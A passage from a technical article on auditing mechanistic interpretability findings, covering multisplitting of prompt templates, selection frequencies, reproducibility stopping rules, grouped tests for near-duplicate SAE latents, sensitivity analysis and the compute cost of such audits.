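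With fewer templates, researchers can still report what happened in each one. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested eight templates with three prompts each. It summarized the results for each template and applied criteria to the eight summaries, without computing p-values for a wider population. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) similarly counted each prompt once, averaging its results over three draws of replacement activations.

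### Selecting and testing in each split

The selection in step 3 includes every choice that depended on the data, such as the layer, the penalty, the number of edges and any filter on the candidates. If the researchers used all the data to choose the layer, the held-out half has already influenced the result. Some steps, such as reading examples and naming a latent, cannot be repeated dozens of times. The auditor should fix the latent's name and test it only on fresh data.

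Information can also leak through replacement values. Many researchers disable an edge by replacing its value with its average over a set of prompts, and that set might include held-out prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* avoided this by using separate sets of 100 prompts for computing averages, for validation and for the final test, and other prompts for discovery.

With γ fixed at 0.5, a component cannot pass if the search selects it in fewer than half of the splits. A lower γ would let components pass with fewer selections.

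Selection frequencies from random halves overstate replicability, because halves from different splits share about half of their templates. To correct for this, the auditor can also run the selection on the held-out half of each split, for comparison only. The two halves of a split share no templates, so if the templates are a random sample, the average overlap between the two selections estimates the overlap between selections from two fresh samples of half the size.

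The overlap also needs a chance level. For two random sets of k components from N candidates, the Jaccard index is about

k / (2N − k)

Mahale uses this formula for circuits in GPT-2 small. The overlap expected by chance is 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges and 0.18 for circuits of 10,000, so an overlap of 0.2 is far above chance for the smaller circuits but close to it for the larger ones. The auditor should compare sets of equal size, because pooling different sizes reversed the result of Mahale's comparison with random circuits. Mahale also points out that exceeding chance is a low bar.

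Effect sizes should be estimated on the held-out halves, since selection inflates estimates from the halves used to select components. The average should include every split that selected the component, because averaging only the significant results would bias the estimate upwards again.

### How many splits to run

Fifty splits may be plenty for one statistic and far too few for another. Ritzwoller and Romano let the results determine the number. Suppose two researchers analyse the same data D with independent sets of random splits and obtain the averages a and a′. The result is (ξ, β)-reproducible if

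P(|a − a′| ≥ ξ, given D) ≤ β

Here ξ is the largest acceptable difference and β is the permitted probability of a larger one. After each new split, the researcher estimates the variance of the average from the g results so far:

v̂ = [1/(g(g − 1))] × Σᵢ (aᵢ − a)²

The researcher stops when

v̂ ≤ ½ × (ξ / z)²

where z is 1.96 for β = 5%. The factor of ½ is there because both researchers' averages vary.

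Suppose the statistic is a circuit's accuracy on held-out prompts, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 between splits. The auditor wants two reruns to differ by less than 0.02 at least 95% of the time. The right-hand side is ½ × (0.02/1.96)² = 0.000052, and v̂ is about 0.0025/g, so the auditor needs about 48 splits. A tolerance of 0.002, which is ten times stricter, would require 100 times as many splits, or about 4,800.

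Estimating a selection frequency reproducibly often takes more splits than estimating an accuracy. For two runs to agree to within 10 percentage points, a frequency near 50% needs about 190 splits and a frequency near 90% needs about 70. Ritzwoller and Romano applied the rule to average p-values from three economics studies, with tolerances of 0.001 or 0.01, and needed on average between about 860 and 2,800 random divisions. Independent reruns then agreed to within the tolerance about 95% of the time, which was the intended rate.

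The guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate as the tolerance shrinks. The researcher also sets a minimum number of splits, ten in these applications, so that a few similar early results do not end the procedure too soon. For a median p-value, the variance has to be estimated by bootstrapping over the splits. Ritzwoller and Romano show that multisplitting tests remain valid when this stopping rule determines the number of splits.

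The rule limits disagreement between reruns, but it does not ensure that the result is correct. If a misleading cue produces the same accuracy in every split, v̂ is zero and the auditor stops at the minimum number of splits. Someone could also still repeat the whole procedure and report the best run, but they would gain less by doing so. In the example, the best of 20 single splits exceeds the average by about 0.09, while the best of 20 complete runs exceeds it by only about 0.013 and takes 960 splits.

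### Two near-duplicate latents

Suppose a sparse probe predicts sentiment from SAE latents, and latents A and B are near-duplicates. Over 20 splits, the probe selects A in nine, B in nine others, and neither in two. Each latent has an adjusted p-value of at most 0.01 in six of its nine splits.

| Tested | Splits that select it | Median p-value | Combined p-value, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 20 | 1 | 1 |
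| B | 9 of 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Group {A, B} | 18 of 20 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.02 |

Neither latent passes alone, because in 11 splits its p-value is 1. The two pass as a group, because in 12 splits the group's p-value is at most 0.01. The auditor can report that the group carries information about sentiment, but should not name one of the two latents as the source.

This result depends on γ. With γ = 0.3, the test uses the sixth-smallest p-value, and each latent passes alone with a combined p-value of at most 0.01/0.3 = 0.033. An analyst who chose γ after seeing the results could report either latent, both or neither.

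The auditor must also define the group before looking at the selections, for example from the correlations between latents on unlabelled text. Grouping A and B because they alternated between splits would use the same labels to form the hypothesis and to test it. For several disjoint groups, Schultheiss and colleagues suggest multiplying a group's p-value in each split by the number of variables selected in that split, divided by how many of them belong to the group. If a split selects six latents, the factor is 6 when one belongs to the group and 3 when two do.

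For a claim about interventions, the corresponding test switches off A and B together, since either may compensate for the loss of the other.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to report groups of features. It argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (carry overlapping linear information). It also offers a screen for unstable pairs of features in models that combine many decision trees. The screen takes little compute because it relies only on how often the trees of a single trained model use each feature. Of the pairs it flagged, 94% to 100% were unstable on three small data sets, but only 48% to 67% were on two data sets with more features, so pairs flagged there need a further test.

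### Confirmation on fresh data

Over many splits, every template is used both to select components and to test them. Fresh templates provide a check that the original data could not have influenced. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* ran such a check for the indirect object task. Before running the model on any fresh prompt, it froze the analysis plan, the prompts and the code, and recorded digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. Every fresh template had a different first clause from the templates already inspected. The paper then applied the same measurements to 12 published pairs of attention heads and 12 control pairs.

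An auditor should record separately whether the original components pass the test on fresh templates and whether a new search on those templates selects them again. The two results can differ. In the earlier example, 40 nearly tied edges compete for ten places in a circuit, and every edge may have a real effect. If they all do, each would tend to pass a sufficiently powerful test on fresh data, but a new search would select it only about a quarter of the time.

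### Variation that splitting cannot reach

Dividing the prompts leaves much of an interpretability study unchanged.

| Source of variation | How an auditor can vary it | Does splitting by template cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in the search | Use new ones in every run | Yes, if each split uses new ones |
| Prompts within a template | Draw new prompts | Partly |
| Templates or topics | Put different ones in each half | Yes, for templates like those in the data |
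| Starting weights of the SAE | Train several dictionaries | No |
| Training run of the model | Train the model again | No |
| Analysts' settings | Rerun under other defensible settings | No |
| A misleading cue in all the prompts | Collect prompts from another source | No |

A probe can select the same latent in all 20 splits even if that latent would be missing from the next dictionary. Five dictionaries are enough to distinguish a latent that nearly always reappears from one that almost never does, but not a 60% chance of reappearing from an 80% chance, because the standard error of the estimated chance is about 0.2. Retraining the model matters if the claim is about models of a certain type, but not if it is about one deployed system.

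Multisplitting cannot detect a stable artefact, because the artefact appears in every split. For example, a latent that responds only to words such as "choice" in Noël's test prompts would have a high selection frequency, a small p-value and a large held-out association. Detecting this artefact would require prompts without those words.

Controls can at least show whether the audit works. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used compiled transformers, which researchers build to carry out a known computation. An auditor could run the protocol on such a network and count how many of the true components pass. As a negative control, the auditor could shuffle the labels and repeat the audit 100 times. With a family-wise error rate of 5%, only about five of these audits should produce any findings.

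### Screening without a true active set

Screening has no clear counterpart in a neural network, because it is unclear which components belong in the active set. Effects can shrink gradually towards zero, so the set depends on the cut-off. The set can also differ between templates, or between circuits that use different but equally good routes.

This also weakens the check for failed screening across splits, because circuits that share no edge might each be an adequate explanation. The combined p-values therefore support claims about named components or groups, but not the claim that a circuit is the complete mechanism. The auditor can check completeness by running each split's circuit on the held-out templates with everything else disabled, though even a perfect score would not show that the circuit is unique.

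Data carving is even harder to transfer, because it requires an explicit description of the selection event. A circuit search combines nonlinear scores, sequential removals and thresholds, and most such pipelines have no description comparable to the lasso's linear inequalities. Tests for saliency maps are among the exceptions. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) concerns another class of algorithms, with applications to feature selection. Being unable to use data carving is less of a problem when researchers can get more data by writing templates than when each observation is a patient.

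### Analysts' choices need a sensitivity analysis

Different settings often measure different effects. If an audit combined their p-values as though the settings were additional splits, a small combined p-value would therefore show only that an effect exists under at least one setting.

The result would also depend on how the analyst compiled the list. Adding five minor variants of a favourable method could move the median. Similarly, Mahale computes no p-value across specifications because they form a designed grid, not a random sample. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) adds that estimates from different analysts are dependent because they share one data set, so averaging them as if they came from separate studies would exaggerate the precision.

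The auditor should instead rerun the audit under each defensible setting and report how the conclusion changes. Measuring only changes in the circuit can be misleading. In Mahale's study, the combination of replacement values and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and the quality measure accounted for less than 1%. Yet the quality measure had the largest influence on the final written statement. Standardising only the choices that most affect circuit size would therefore have left most of the disagreement between statements in place.

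Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise, the selected circuit changed with the amount of noise. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. A circuit found at one noise level may therefore not describe how the model handles larger or smaller changes.

Even a long list of settings can omit the choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the analytical choices that Breznau and colleagues identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results. *ForkSCOPE* therefore derives its list of choices from completed analyses instead of writing one in advance. This could help an auditor find overlooked settings, but it cannot reveal choices that every analyst made the same way.

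### Published proposals for auditing interpretability

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs auditing standards before others can rely on its findings in areas such as medicine. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs the same task. A third paper concluded that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

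Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for continuous reviewing, guidelines that the community develops there, and tools that trace which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. Their example guidelines include testing on held-out distributions, running the method on null baselines such as random models, and reporting unfavourable cases. They deliberately leave more specific guidelines to the community, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

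A multisplitting audit could be one such guideline, while the platform would address selective reporting, which no single audit can fix. If ten teams each audit a different false claim at the 5% level, the chance that at least one claim passes is 40%. Readers who see only the successful audit will be misled. Lan and colleagues want the platform to collect negative results and failed replications, which would let readers see the other nine audits. They acknowledge that the platform depends on users it does not yet have.

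*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that an auditor could use in step 4. The table lists four of them.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejecting it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt | Against the circuit |
| Independence | With the circuit disabled, the rest of the model's performance is unrelated to the full model's | Against the circuit |
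| Minimality | Removing a given edge usually matters more than removing an irrelevant one | Against the circuit |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than less than a set share of random circuits | For the circuit |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, so Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from those paths. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

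Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed the first three tests. Among circuits found in trained models, the one for repeating earlier text passed two, and the one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for making greater-than comparisons passed none.

A circuit passes the first three tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Suppose a circuit does worse than the full model on 60% of prompts. With a negligible tolerance, an equivalence test at the 5% level would miss this 87% of the time with 20 prompts, but less than 1% of the time with 500. The Bonferroni correction similarly makes each unnecessary edge harder to detect in a large circuit. The sufficiency test is better designed for an audit, because a circuit passes only when the data reject the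 null hypothesis. But beating random circuits is only modest evidence for a circuit that was found by search.

Méloux and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues' tests take the circuit as fixed. To account for selection, an auditor could select a circuit on one half of each split and run the tests on the held-out half. The auditor could then report how often a circuit passes and how much the passing circuits overlap.

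*Certified Circuits* (2026) is closer to multisplitting. It reruns the search on 1,000 random subsets of the data, includes a component only if its selection probability exceeds a threshold, and abstains on borderline cases. It also guarantees stability against a limited number of changes to the data set. In image models, 40 repetitions with different seeds gave very similar circuits for each of 100 classes. The method resembles stability selection more than a significance test, because high selection frequencies alone do not establish an effect on held-out data. Near-duplicates could also cause problems, since any threshold above 45% would exclude both latents A and B in the earlier example.

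In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) compare the search for circuits with variable selection, and worry that researchers fit interpretations to a few chosen examples. They propose measuring the variance that a circuit explains, as R² does in regression, and using multiple-testing methods to screen thousands of neurons. For clusters of related neurons, they suggest the group lasso, which selects or drops whole groups of variables. The variance measure would be a useful effect size for step 6, but two circuits with no edges in common could score equally well. The group lasso could reduce the switching between near-duplicates, although the researcher would still have to choose the groups.

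### What an audit would cost

The auditor can score every edge exactly once per prompt and reuse those scores in every split. This works because an edge's score on one prompt does not depend on the other prompts, provided that the replacement values come from that prompt's own corrupted version. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the auditor would store about 32 million numbers and repeat only the averaging and selection in each split. With 48 splits, testing each split's circuit on 500 held-out prompts adds 24,000 circuit runs. Repeating the exact scoring on half of the prompts in each split would instead take about 1.6 billion runs of the model.

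The same shortcut works for probes, because the auditor can store the model's activations. It fails for ACDC, because the auditor has to rerun its sequential removals in every split.

Testing new dictionaries and new settings takes more compute. Every additional SAE needs its own training run, and Mahale's analysis required a sweep of 1,320 combinations of discovery settings. An auditor who receives a single circuit has to run such a sweep before measuring the stability of a claim. Mahale describes the measurement itself as needing little compute compared with the sweep. Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive testing to be computationally prohibitive for the largest models.

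AI agents could reduce the human work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts independently test the same hypothesis on the same data, while a separate AI auditor checked each analysis for valid methods. This reproduced, at low cost, the kind of disagreement seen between human teams. Similar agents could try defensible settings for a circuit search. But the audit report would have to include the agents' prompts, as Bertran and colleagues recommend, because an instruction to look for a particular result could influence all the agents.

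Getting the original code to run may be the first obstacle. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated system to evaluate interpretability research by running the research code. On average, 60% of the checks on execution quality and 27% of the checks on consistency failed. The execution failures were often due to missing packages or mismatched model components.

An auditor with a limited budget would therefore do better to run the code, store the scores and complete the splits before training any new dictionary, because these steps take less compute. If the search selects a latent in only a fifth of the splits, and selects its group no more often, the claim has already failed, and the auditor can reserve retraining for claims that pass.
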